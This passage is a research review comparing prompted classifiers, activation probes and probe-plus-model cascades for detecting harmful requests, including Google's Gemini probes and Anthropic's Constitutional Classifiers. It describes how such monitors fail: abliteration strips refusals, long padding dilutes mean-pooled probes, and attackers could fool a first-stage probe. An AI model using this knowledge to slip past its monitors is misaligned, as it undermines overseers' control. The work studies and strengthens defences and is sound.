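The table shows F1 averaged over five datasets: OpenAI's moderation data, both versions of Aegis, the WildGuardMix test set, and HHI, a collection of harmful and harmless instructions that resemble each other.

| Model | Prompted | Prefix Probing | HSF | FJD | Perplexity |
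|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.6% | 73.3% | 69.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.7% | 84.3% | 73.8% | 71.2% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.5% | 85.0% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2% | 83.4% | 75.1% | 66.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.3% | 83.5% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.9% | 86.1% | 75.8% | 72.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 65.7% | 36.9% |
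| Qwen3-32B | 85.9% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% | 35.1% |

With prompting, model families of similar size differ by at most about 2 points. Llama 3.1 is last among the 7B and 8B models but beats Qwen2.5 at about 70B. The two Llama models differ by 3.8 points, so size matters more here than family. Generation also matters less than size, as Qwen3 beats Qwen2.5 by 1.8 points at the smaller size and by 0.6 at 32B.

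Model families differ more clearly with Prefix Probing, which trails prompting by 6 to 7 points on the two Qwen3 models. On every other model, it beats prompting or trails it by at most 2.4 points.

### Whether prompting sets an upper limit

On four of the eight models Yang and colleagues tested, another method scored a higher F1 than the prompted classifier, whose score they treat as the upper limit for methods that depend on the same model. Prefix Probing did so on Phi-4, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. On Qwen2.5-32B, SelfDefend scored 85.5%, 0.2 points above the prompted classifier. SelfDefend also prompts the model to judge the input but words the request differently, so the limit partly depends on the choice of prompt.

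These margins are small and could be due to chance. Tillman and Mossing, and McKenzie and colleagues, provide stronger evidence against the limit. Their probes beat prompting on the same model once trained on suitable labels.

HSF's low scores may reflect its training data, so they don't show that probes in general fall 8 to 13 points short of prompting. Yang and colleagues trained it on three datasets, none of them among the five test sets. One was Dolly, which contains only ordinary instructions, so the classifier may have learned to treat Dolly's style as harmless. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested mostly on sources outside their training data, and their logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.5%, though over different benchmarks. On WildGuardMix, which supplied their training data, their prototype method reached 88.0% with the same 8B model. Prefix Probing reached 80.8% on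 WildGuardMix with Llama-3.1-70B.

### Guard models from the same families

A guard model can do worse than the general-purpose model it is based on. Across the five datasets, Llama Guard 3 averaged 78.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.9% with prompting alone. The newer Llama Guard 4 averaged 74.6%. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard (based on Mistral) both averaged 85.6%, and Google's ShieldGemma (based on Gemma 2) averaged 66.9%.

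The ranking of models also changes with the dataset. Llama Guard 3 scores higher than WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation data (79.2% against 72.1%) but lower on Aegis 1.0 (64.9% against 87.5%). Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these differences are more likely to come from their training data and definitions of harm than from their size.

### Harm directions in twelve small models

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated the effects of model family and alignment training more carefully. He tested base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" variants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. An abliterated model is an instruction-tuned model whose weights outside developers have edited to stop it refusing.

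Abliteration starts from the refusal direction, the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the last token before the reply. The developers change the weights so that the layers can no longer add to the activations along this direction.

Llorente-Saguer looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each variant. He used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and took the maximum of each number over all tokens in a prompt. He compared three ways of finding the direction:

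- The mean difference subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. A prompt's score is the weighted sum of its activation along this direction.
- The optimised direction starts from the mean difference and improves it with a smooth version of AUROC. For every pair of a harmful and a harmless prompt, it takes the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. A harmful prompt that scores 2 higher contributes 0.88, and one that scores 1 lower contributes 0.27. Training rotates the direction to raise the average.
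- The third method scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and a trained direction, which ignores the activation's length.

The test set contained 670 harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench (a set of 100 harmful requests), and 750 harmless prompts from Alpaca and XSTest. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Family | Variant | AUROC, mean difference | Recall, mean difference | AUROC, optimised | Recall, optimised |
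|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | base | 0.974 | 66% | 0.987 | 84% |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.975 | 65% | 0.988 | 83% |
| | abliterated | 0.961 | 53% | 0.981 | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | base | 0.987 | 83% | 0.987 | 84% |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.964 | 64% | 0.979 | 79% |
| | abliterated | 0.958 | 58% | 0.974 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | base | 0.974 | 68% | 0.980 | 82% |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.988 | 86% | 0.988 | 86% |
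| | abliterated | 0.989 | 87% | 0.991 | 89% |
| Gemma-3-1B | base | 0.969 | 71% | 0.970 | 71% |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.979 | 76% | 0.981 | 77% |
| | abliterated | 0.977 | 72% | 0.980 | 74% |

With the mean difference, instruction-tuned Llama had an AUROC of 0.988 and a recall of 85.7%, against 0.975 and 65.4% for Qwen2.5. The optimised direction reduced the gap in recall from 20 points to 2, so most of the apparent difference between these families came from the simpler method working less well on Qwen2.5. Averaged over all 12 models, the angle method had an AUROC of 0.962 and a recall of 61%.

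The difference in model size also complicates the comparison. The Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its activations contain 2,048 numbers instead of 896. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because the threshold depends on only seven or eight of the 750 harmless prompts. For the optimised direction on abliterated Qwen2.5, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 46% to 84%.

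Llorente-Saguer repeated the experiment on larger Qwen3.5 models. For the instruction-tuned variant, the mean-difference probe's recall rose from 82% at 0.8B to 89% at 9B. For the base variant, it fell from 82% at 0.8B to 72% at 4B, then rose to 86% at 9B, so larger models didn't always give better probes.

### Layer and input format

The 82% for instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B differs from the 64% in the table because the two figures come from different layers. Llorente-Saguer chose layer 22 for the main results, using 100 validation prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca. The comparison across sizes used layer 10, which had worked best for the base model. Qwen3.5 at layer 10 is within a point of Llama at the layer chosen for Llama's base model, but at layer 22 it ranks last among the four instruction-tuned models.

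Qwen2.5 is more sensitive to the choice of layer than the other families. Between layers 2 and 20, the AUROC of both the mean difference and the optimised direction fell below 0.80, while in the other three families it stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onward. With either method, a middle layer that worked on Llama would therefore give a poor probe on Qwen2.5. The angle method stayed above 0.95 on the same layers.

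Input format affected recall more than most differences between families did. Average recall across the four instruction-tuned models was 69% when Llorente-Saguer used the last token of the bare prompt, and 91% when he added the chat format, in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Recall rose in every family, by 14 to 30 points. Like the added questions that David and Fomin tested, the markers may make the model gather information about the whole prompt at the last token.

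### What the models without refusals show

Probes on all four abliterated models still have an AUROC above 0.95, so removing a model's ability to refuse doesn't remove its information about harm. That information doesn't depend on alignment training either, because base models also have it. An operator could therefore put a probe on a model that no longer refuses anything. Prefix Probing might not work on such a model because it measures the tendency to refuse, but Yang and colleagues didn't test any abliterated models.

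Llorente-Saguer's claim that abliterated models match the instruction-tuned ones to within 0.003 AUROC is too strong. In his results for Qwen2.5, AUROC fell by 0.014 with the mean difference and by 0.007 with the optimised direction. Recall fell by about 12 points with both, although the confidence intervals overlap. Llama's results improved slightly after abliteration.

He also removed the refusal direction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Probes that used the last token in the chat format lost at least 0.19 AUROC, while those that took the maximum over all tokens changed by 0.02 or less. The two kinds of probe used different information, which is another reason not to treat one direction as the model's representation of harm.

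Unedited models also sometimes give harmful answers to prompts they classify as unsafe. Yang and colleagues asked models whether harmful prompts from OpenAI's moderation data were unsafe, then had them answer the same prompts normally. For about 5% of the prompts, the model gave a harmful answer despite having classified the prompt as unsafe.

### Punctuation and questions

Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, but almost no Alpaca prompt does. Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed it before extracting activations. His finding suggests that earlier probes trained on similar pairs of datasets may have learned such cues.

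It also casts doubt on his companion study of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), in which he tried to detect harm without any harmful training examples. He took the last-token activations of 200 harmless prompts and found the direction along which they varied most. He then flagged a new prompt as suspicious if the angle between its activation and this direction was unusually large or small.

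The method had an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964 against Alpaca and 1.000 against XSTest. Harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in Qwen3.5 but smaller ones in Qwen2.5, so classifying prompts with large angles as harmful would have failed on Qwen2.5. But the study doesn't mention removing final punctuation, and without that step the last token of an AdvBench prompt would be a full stop. The harmful prompts had nearly identical angles, which Llorente-Saguer attributes to their shared template. In the 12-model study, methods that used no harmful examples had an AUROC of at most 0.77. Those methods also pooled the tokens differently, so punctuation may not explain the whole difference.

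Prompts can still differ in form after punctuation is removed. On average, the 12-model study's probes separated HarmBench from XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts (AUROC 0.979) better than from Alpaca's ordinary instructions (0.961). One would expect a detector of harm to do worse on XSTest than on Alpaca, and none of Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma did better on it. Many XSTest prompts are questions, while HarmBench and Alpaca consist largely of instructions, so the probes may have partly used this difference.

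### Moving a probe between variants and families

A harm direction found on a base model usually worked on the instruction-tuned version, with a loss of at most 0.010 AUROC for Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2. The exception was Gemma 3, whose harm direction rotated by 73 degrees during instruction tuning. With the base model's direction, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922 and recall from 75% to 18%. A new direction restored both. Tsatsos saw no such failure, but he tested only Qwen and Llama models, whose harm directions rotated by 35 degrees or less.

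*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports larger transfer losses for probes that monitor a model's replies than for probes that monitor the user's prompts. Reply probes trained on instruction-tuned models scored 0.942 on Mistral and 1.000 on Llama, but 0.717 and 0.700 on the corresponding base models.

The same paper reports results for reply probes trained on Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. All had an AUROC of about 0.97 or more on data like their training data, but the cosine similarity between the probes' weights was below 0.02 for every pair of families. The paper concludes that each model has a different detection direction. The low similarity is weak evidence that the families represent harm differently, because separately trained models need not encode the same information in the same position in an activation. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers would typically have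 a similarity of about 0.016. The best Llama probe used layer 1, where a model has combined little information between tokens, so simple cues in the wording may explain its perfect score.

### Which family leads

The table lists the leading family in comparisons that used the same method on several families.

| Method | Comparison | Leader | Does the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yang and colleagues, 7B and 8B models | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 leads at about 70B, where Qwen3 was not tested |
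| Prompting | Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 7B and 8B models | Qwen2.5 on precision, Llama 3 or Mistral on recall | Yes, on all three datasets |
| Prompting | Ye and colleagues, recall on hate without swearing | Gemma 3 | No, Gemma 3 is last when the models reason first |
| Prefix Probing | Yang and colleagues, largest Llama and Qwen2.5 models and Phi-4 | Qwen2.5 on three of five datasets | No, Llama 3.1 leads on Aegis 1.0 and Phi-4 on WildGuardMix |
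| Probing | Yang and colleagues, HSF | Qwen2.5 | Yes, at every size, by 0.9 to 2.0 points |
| Probing | Chrabąszcz and colleagues, 7B and 8B models | OLMo 2 | Yes, with three kinds of classifier |
| Probing | Llorente-Saguer, small instruction-tuned models | Llama 3.2 against Alpaca | No, Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3 leads against XSTest |
| Probing | David and Fomin, no added text | Qwen3.5 on AUROC | No, Llama 3.1 is slightly ahead on recall at 1% false positives |

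No model family consistently performs best with either zero-shot prompting or probes. When the ranking does hold across datasets, as in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, it mostly reflects how readily each model answers "yes".

A model family that does badly under prompting can still do well under probing. OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful texts in Hu's prompting test, but had the highest F1 of the four models that Chrabąszcz and colleagues probed. A probe classifies a model's activations, so a bias against answering "yes" doesn't affect it.

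A probe's performance depends little on the model family when it is trained on enough labels from the right source. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, an undated page of results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports test-set F1 scores between 84.2% and 85.5% for logistic regression probes trained on Aegis 2.0, using Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues did almost as well on the same dataset with Llama-3.1-8B.

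The families differed more on a Russian version of the data. Macro F1 fell to between 40% and 46% for four of the five probes, but only to 70% for the fifth, on a Gemma 3 model. The page labels that model as instruction-tuned but lists the same download name for it as for the base model, so the reason for its advantage is unclear. On Gemma 2, macro F1 fell from 81% to 46%, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. The Gemma 2 probe still ranked Russian texts fairly well, so a new classification threshold would probably have recovered much of the loss.

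Prompt wording can also favour one family over another. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs for Low-Resource Offensive Language* (2026) compared several prompt styles for detecting offensive Danish, mostly on lightly fine-tuned models. Llama did fairly well with the same style in every test. Mistral's best style changed between tests, and its performance dropped sharply with some prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Comparing families with a single prompt can therefore produce a ranking that another prompt would reverse.

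### Tests on newer models

Most of the evidence comes from small models or earlier generations. Khatri and colleagues published in 2026 but used only Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. A study by He and colleagues used the same Llama model, along with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Researchers have tested some models released in 2026. Llorente-Saguer and Fomin each trained probes on Qwen3.5, as did David and Fomin, who also used Gemma-4-12B. Xiong prompted Gemma 4 to identify hate speech. No published study appears to compare prompting and probing on larger open-weight models from 2026.

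## Systems built for production, and cascades of the two methods

Google and Anthropic have built probes to screen requests to their chatbots. Their studies measure compute as well as accuracy, and some of their data comes from real traffic. But each company assessed its own system, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because the models are closed and most of the data is private.

### What each method costs to run

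A probe reuses activations that the chatbot computes anyway, while a prompted classifier usually has to process the text again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can double the cost of running a chatbot if the classifier is about as large as the chatbot. A smaller classifier costs less. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost.

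*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model with a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the separate model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The table applies these figures to a 1,000-token text and gives the extra operations in trillions. It counts two operations per parameter for each token and ignores the classification question.

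| Classifier | A 27B chatbot is already reading the text | No model is reading the text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe on the 27B model | 0.0004 | 54 |
| Prompted 4B model | 8 | 8 |
| Prompted 27B model, separate pass | 54 | 54 |

The last column applies to operators that don't already run a chatbot, such as a news site that moderates its readers' comments. If the probe uses a middle layer, the site can stop running the 27B model at that layer and save about half the computation, but that is still more than prompting the 4B model takes. The site should choose between the two methods based on accuracy and how many labeled examples it has, because both need about the same computation on the same model.

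Having the chatbot itself answer a question placed after the conversation also avoids most of a prompted classifier's extra computation. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that such a question adds about 3% to the chatbot's own computation, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary probe. They trained a probe on the resulting activations, but reading the model's own answer would take about the same computation.

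### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Such prompts are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work and also resemble ordinary programming requests. The study covers what users type but not what the chatbot replies. Google used the study's findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini.

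The training data consisted of 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. The researchers deliberately made the test data different. For example, some of the harmless training prompts came from users of one Google product, while the harmless short prompts in the test were coding requests, some of them from users of another Google product. The test also included prompts of around 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with large amounts of code. The researchers trained only one probe on prompts of this length, as a comparison.

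There were nine test sets, five with attacks and four with harmless prompts. To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined the nine error rates in a weighted average:

test error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

Each set of ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, each set of attacks 5, and each set of benign look-alikes 2. Attacks are very rare in real traffic, so the researchers wanted a classifier that almost never flags ordinary prompts, and they accepted some false alarms on security questions. They also used these weights to choose each probe's threshold on separate validation data.

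The table gives five of the nine error rates and the published test error.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Test error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
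| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Window probe, scored by single tokens | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 2.50% |
| Window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
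| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The selected probe, which the researchers chose for further experiments, had the same recall as prompted Flash on short attacks, 91.4%, but flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be about 12% for the probe and 23% for Flash. The probe did better on benign look-alikes, flagging 7% of the short ones compared with 14% for Flash. It also missed fewer long attacks than Flash, but about twice as many attacks that developed over several turns.

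Some of these differences are based on few examples. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, which would mean the probe missed about 7 and Flash about 14. They are also consistent with a set of only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, where one more mistake raises the error rate by 1.6 points.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks because averaging dilutes the scores of the harmful tokens. Suppose a probe gives each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1, and flags a text if the mean is above 0. With 100 harmless tokens around the request, the mean is 2 and the probe flags the text. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request, so the probe misses it.

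An attention-weighted mean helps only if it gives the harmful tokens much more weight than the others. The weights grow exponentially with the attention scores. In the short text, the harmful tokens get half of the total weight even if all the scores are equal. In the long text, they get half only if their scores are higher than the others by ln(899,900 / 100), or about 9.1. Training a probe on short prompts does not require it to learn such a large gap. This is consistent with the plain attention probe missing 88% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues describe this design as flagging too many long texts, but in their results it flagged none of the harmless ones.

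One fix is to take the maximum over short windows of text. The selected probe first passes each token's activation through a small non-linear network. It then slides a ten-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted mean within each window and keeps the highest mean. In the example, a window inside the harmful request has a mean of 5, no matter how much code surrounds the request.

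Taking the maximum score has the opposite risk, because a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance. If one harmless token in a million had a very high score, the chance of finding at least one would be 0.1% in a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% in a text of 900,000 tokens. Averaging over a window reduces this risk, since several neighbouring tokens have to score high together. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, while five versions that used the highest single token score flagged between 1.9% and 82%.

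The researchers also tried training on long prompts. That lowered the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's chips. They also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search covered about 2,500 designs and also led to taking maxima. Its best design had a test error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's.

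The new designs seem to matter mainly when inputs are longer than the training texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the open model Gemma-2-9B and tested them on texts from the same sources as the training texts, mostly about ethics and news. The plain attention probe did at least as well as the window probe in this test.

### Whether a probe beat the language models

Kramár and colleagues write that the window probe scored by single tokens "outperforms all LLMs", but in their main table its test error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. The latest version of the paper still contains both the claim and the table.

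The claim may be left over from an earlier draft that gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. In an appendix that uses those weights, two window probes have the lowest errors, 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But even then, the probe named in the claim has an error of 0.95%, slightly higher than Pro's.

The order changes because the researchers could adjust the probes to the new weights. They raised the selected probe's threshold until it flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, but it then missed 17% of short attacks. The prompted models only wrote a verdict, so they had no threshold to adjust and their error rates stayed the same. Eight other prompts shifted the balance between false alarms and misses, but none was better than the original on both. A logit score from Flash would have made the comparison fairer and might have lowered Flash's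 error under either set of weights.

The published test errors also don't match the stated weights. They fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, the same as for benign look-alikes, instead of the stated 5. Recalculating with a weight of 5 gives errors of about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the window probe scored by single tokens, 4.2% for both Pro and the selected probe, and 12.3% for the mean-pooled linear probe. Flash still has the lowest error, but Pro no longer has the second lowest.

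These rankings are uncertain because the researchers trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Another 100 attempts could give a noticeably different result. Still, the best probes performed almost as well as a good prompted model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues also tested cascades of a probe and a prompted model, in which the operator sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The table shows invented results for thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95 on 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are attacks.

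| Probe score | Harmless prompts | Attacks | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.2 or lower | 9,300 | 4 | Pass |
| Between 0.2 and 0.95 | 590 | 36 | Ask the language model |
| 0.95 or higher | 10 | 60 | Flag |

Suppose the language model flags 30 of the 36 attacks it receives and 20 of the 590 harmless prompts. The cascade then catches 90 attacks and raises 30 false alarms, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%. With a single threshold, the probe alone would have a recall of 96% and a precision of 14% at 0.2, or a recall of 60% and a precision of 86% at 0.95. The language model reads 626 prompts, so the cascade takes about 6% as much compute as running the language model on every prompt.

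Nearly all of this saving comes from the lower threshold. The upper threshold keeps only 70 prompts from going to the language model, and these include the probe's ten most confident false alarms, which the language model therefore cannot correct. The cascade also misses the four attacks that score below the lower threshold, however good the language model is.

To find good thresholds, the researchers used a procedure that starts with every prompt going to the language model:

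1. Rank the validation prompts by the probe's score.
2. Calculate how much error the probe would add per saved call if it passed the lowest-scoring prompts itself.
3. Do the same for letting the probe flag the highest-scoring prompts.
4. Choose whichever adds less error per saved call, and repeat until the cost is low enough.

The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The procedure doesn't require balanced data, unlike the rule McKenzie and colleagues used.

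Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The large saving is more certain than the small gain in accuracy. They give the errors only in graphs, where most of the confidence intervals overlap, and they picked the best points on the curve by looking at test results, which makes the cascade appear somewhat better than it would be on new data. They also put the share of prompts that the lowest-error version sends to Flash at 8% in one passage and about 3% in another.

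Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, even though the estimate left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. A larger model is therefore not always the better choice for uncertain cases.

### Anthropic's probes on Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons, using about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them harmful. The harmful test data included 2,500 prompts that people had written to get past the safeguards of other Claude models. Some of the harmless test prompts came from OR-Bench, so false-positive rates were probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

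The study compared three kinds of linear probe:

- A mean probe averages the activations over all tokens.
- A moving-average probe uses the same weights but scores each token separately, keeps a running average and takes its highest value.
- A suffix probe uses the last token after an added question about biological harm, which makes it a form of prompted probing.

The running average is half the new token's score plus half the previous average. If a single token scores 0.9 and all others score 0, the average peaks at 0.45. Three such tokens in a row raise it to 0.79. One stray token is therefore less likely to trigger a flag than a short harmful passage.

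For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned separate language models of several sizes. They measured performance with log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false-positive rates. The moving-average and suffix probes did better than a separate model that costs 2% as much to run as the chatbot, but worse than one that costs 9%. The mean probe did worse than a model that costs 0.6%. A classifier made by retraining only the chatbot's last layer costs about 4% and matched a separate model that costs 25%. Anthropic doesn't publish the real costs of the probes and the retrained layer, so the cost figures for these two are illustrative.

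The moving-average probe did much worse in Google's study, which used the same formula on much longer texts and with more misleading benign examples. It flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so a design that works for one kind of traffic can be unusable for another.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested cascades with a single threshold. The first classifier passes everything below it, and the largest fine-tuned model decides the rest. The cost on harmless traffic is

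total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. With a probe costing 0.1% of the large model and f at 5%, the total is 5.1%. The best cascades cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. For the moving-average probe, this means sending on fewer than 9.9% of harmless prompts.

Some cascades did slightly better than the large model alone. A cascade flags a prompt only if both stages classify it as harmful, so the probe can remove some of the large model's false alarms. This gain might not hold against real attackers. The people who wrote the 2,500 prompts had no access to these probes, and an attacker who learned to fool the probe could keep prompts from ever reaching the large model. The researchers call for tests in which people try to defeat the probes directly.

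### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It puts a linear probe in front of a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe reads the prompt and the reply, and updates its score while Sonnet is writing.

Training such a probe is harder than training one on finished texts, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange can have a harmless beginning, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that beginning as harmless. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score over 16 neighbouring tokens and weighted each position in the training loss in proportion to e raised to this averaged score.

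If the averaged scores at three positions in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 4, the weights are 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%, so the probe is hardly penalised for its low scores at the start. In a harmless exchange, the same weights would put almost all the penalty on the position that wrongly scored 4, which is useful because a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a reply.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information from Claude. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed harmful replies in about 1.4% of the exchanges, and probes on fewer layers did worse. Some exchanges contained no harmful reply, so this does not imply a recall of 98.6%.

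The probe almost matched the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 and beat a fine-tuned model about a third of Haiku's size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the logit scores of the probe and Haiku worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two fine-tuned models. The probe's scores correlated less with Haiku's than the smaller model's did, so its mistakes were probably more independent of Haiku's. The researchers tuned the weights of each combination on the test data, which may exaggerate the gain a little, although equal weights did almost as well.

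In the final system, an exchange goes to Haiku if the probe's score passes a threshold. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times Haiku's. The table compares this system with three earlier Anthropic systems. Cost is relative to the oldest, and the last column is the share of real traffic that each system refused.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
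| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The eightfold saving over the cascade of two language models comes from the share of traffic each stage handles. In the older cascade, the first model read all traffic, using a third as much compute as the second model would, and passed on about 10%. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second model on everything. The new probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055.

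Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.050% refusal rate in December 2025 on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first such system, but two of the earlier systems in the table had lower rates. Out of a million exchanges, the new system would refuse about 500 and the cascade of two language models about 360. The new system's probe would send about 55,000 to the next stage, where more than 99% would pass. At that threshold, the probe would therefore block far too many exchanges if it were used alone.

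The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. The study doesn't report how many of the refused exchanges were harmful, so precision on real traffic is unknown. Recall is also unknown. Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the cascade of two language models. The new system's rate is lower, but one discovery is too few to show that it is harder to defeat.

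Both Anthropic studies used a fine-tuned model as the second stage, so neither shows how well a zero-shot prompt would do there. Of these cascades, only Google's combines a probe with a prompted classifier.

### Probes that do more work on uncertain texts

A single probe can also work as a cascade. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that starts with a linear term and adds further terms only if its classification is uncertain. The second term depends on products of two numbers in the activation, the third on products of three, and so on up to five. These products can represent combinations, such as two features that indicate harm only when they occur together.

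The researchers train the linear probe first and then add one term at a time, leaving the earlier ones unchanged. The probe can therefore stop after any term and still give a usable score. The operator chooses a limit. If it is 0.1, the probe stops once its estimated probability of harm is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Suppose the linear part gives 0.4, which converts to a probability of 0.60. The second term adds 0.9, which raises the probability to 0.79. The third adds 1.2 and raises it to 0.92, so the probe flags the text without computing the last two terms.

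Each added term takes about 64 times as much computation as the linear probe, and the full version takes about 257 times as much. If 99 of 100 texts stop after the linear part and the other one uses every term, the average computation per text is about 3.6 times that of the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues found that stopping early often gave about the same F1 as always computing every term.

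The table shows F1 on the WildGuardMix test set for the linear probe and for the full version.

| Language model | Linear probe | All five terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2% | 84.5% |

The gains are at most 1.4 points. Even the full version needs far less computation than a separate language model, so stopping early saves little computation when a chatbot is already running. The design also averages activations over all tokens before it computes any terms. On very long inputs it would probably miss harmful passages, as Google's mean-pooled probe does, because averaging dilutes their signal and extra terms couldn't recover it.
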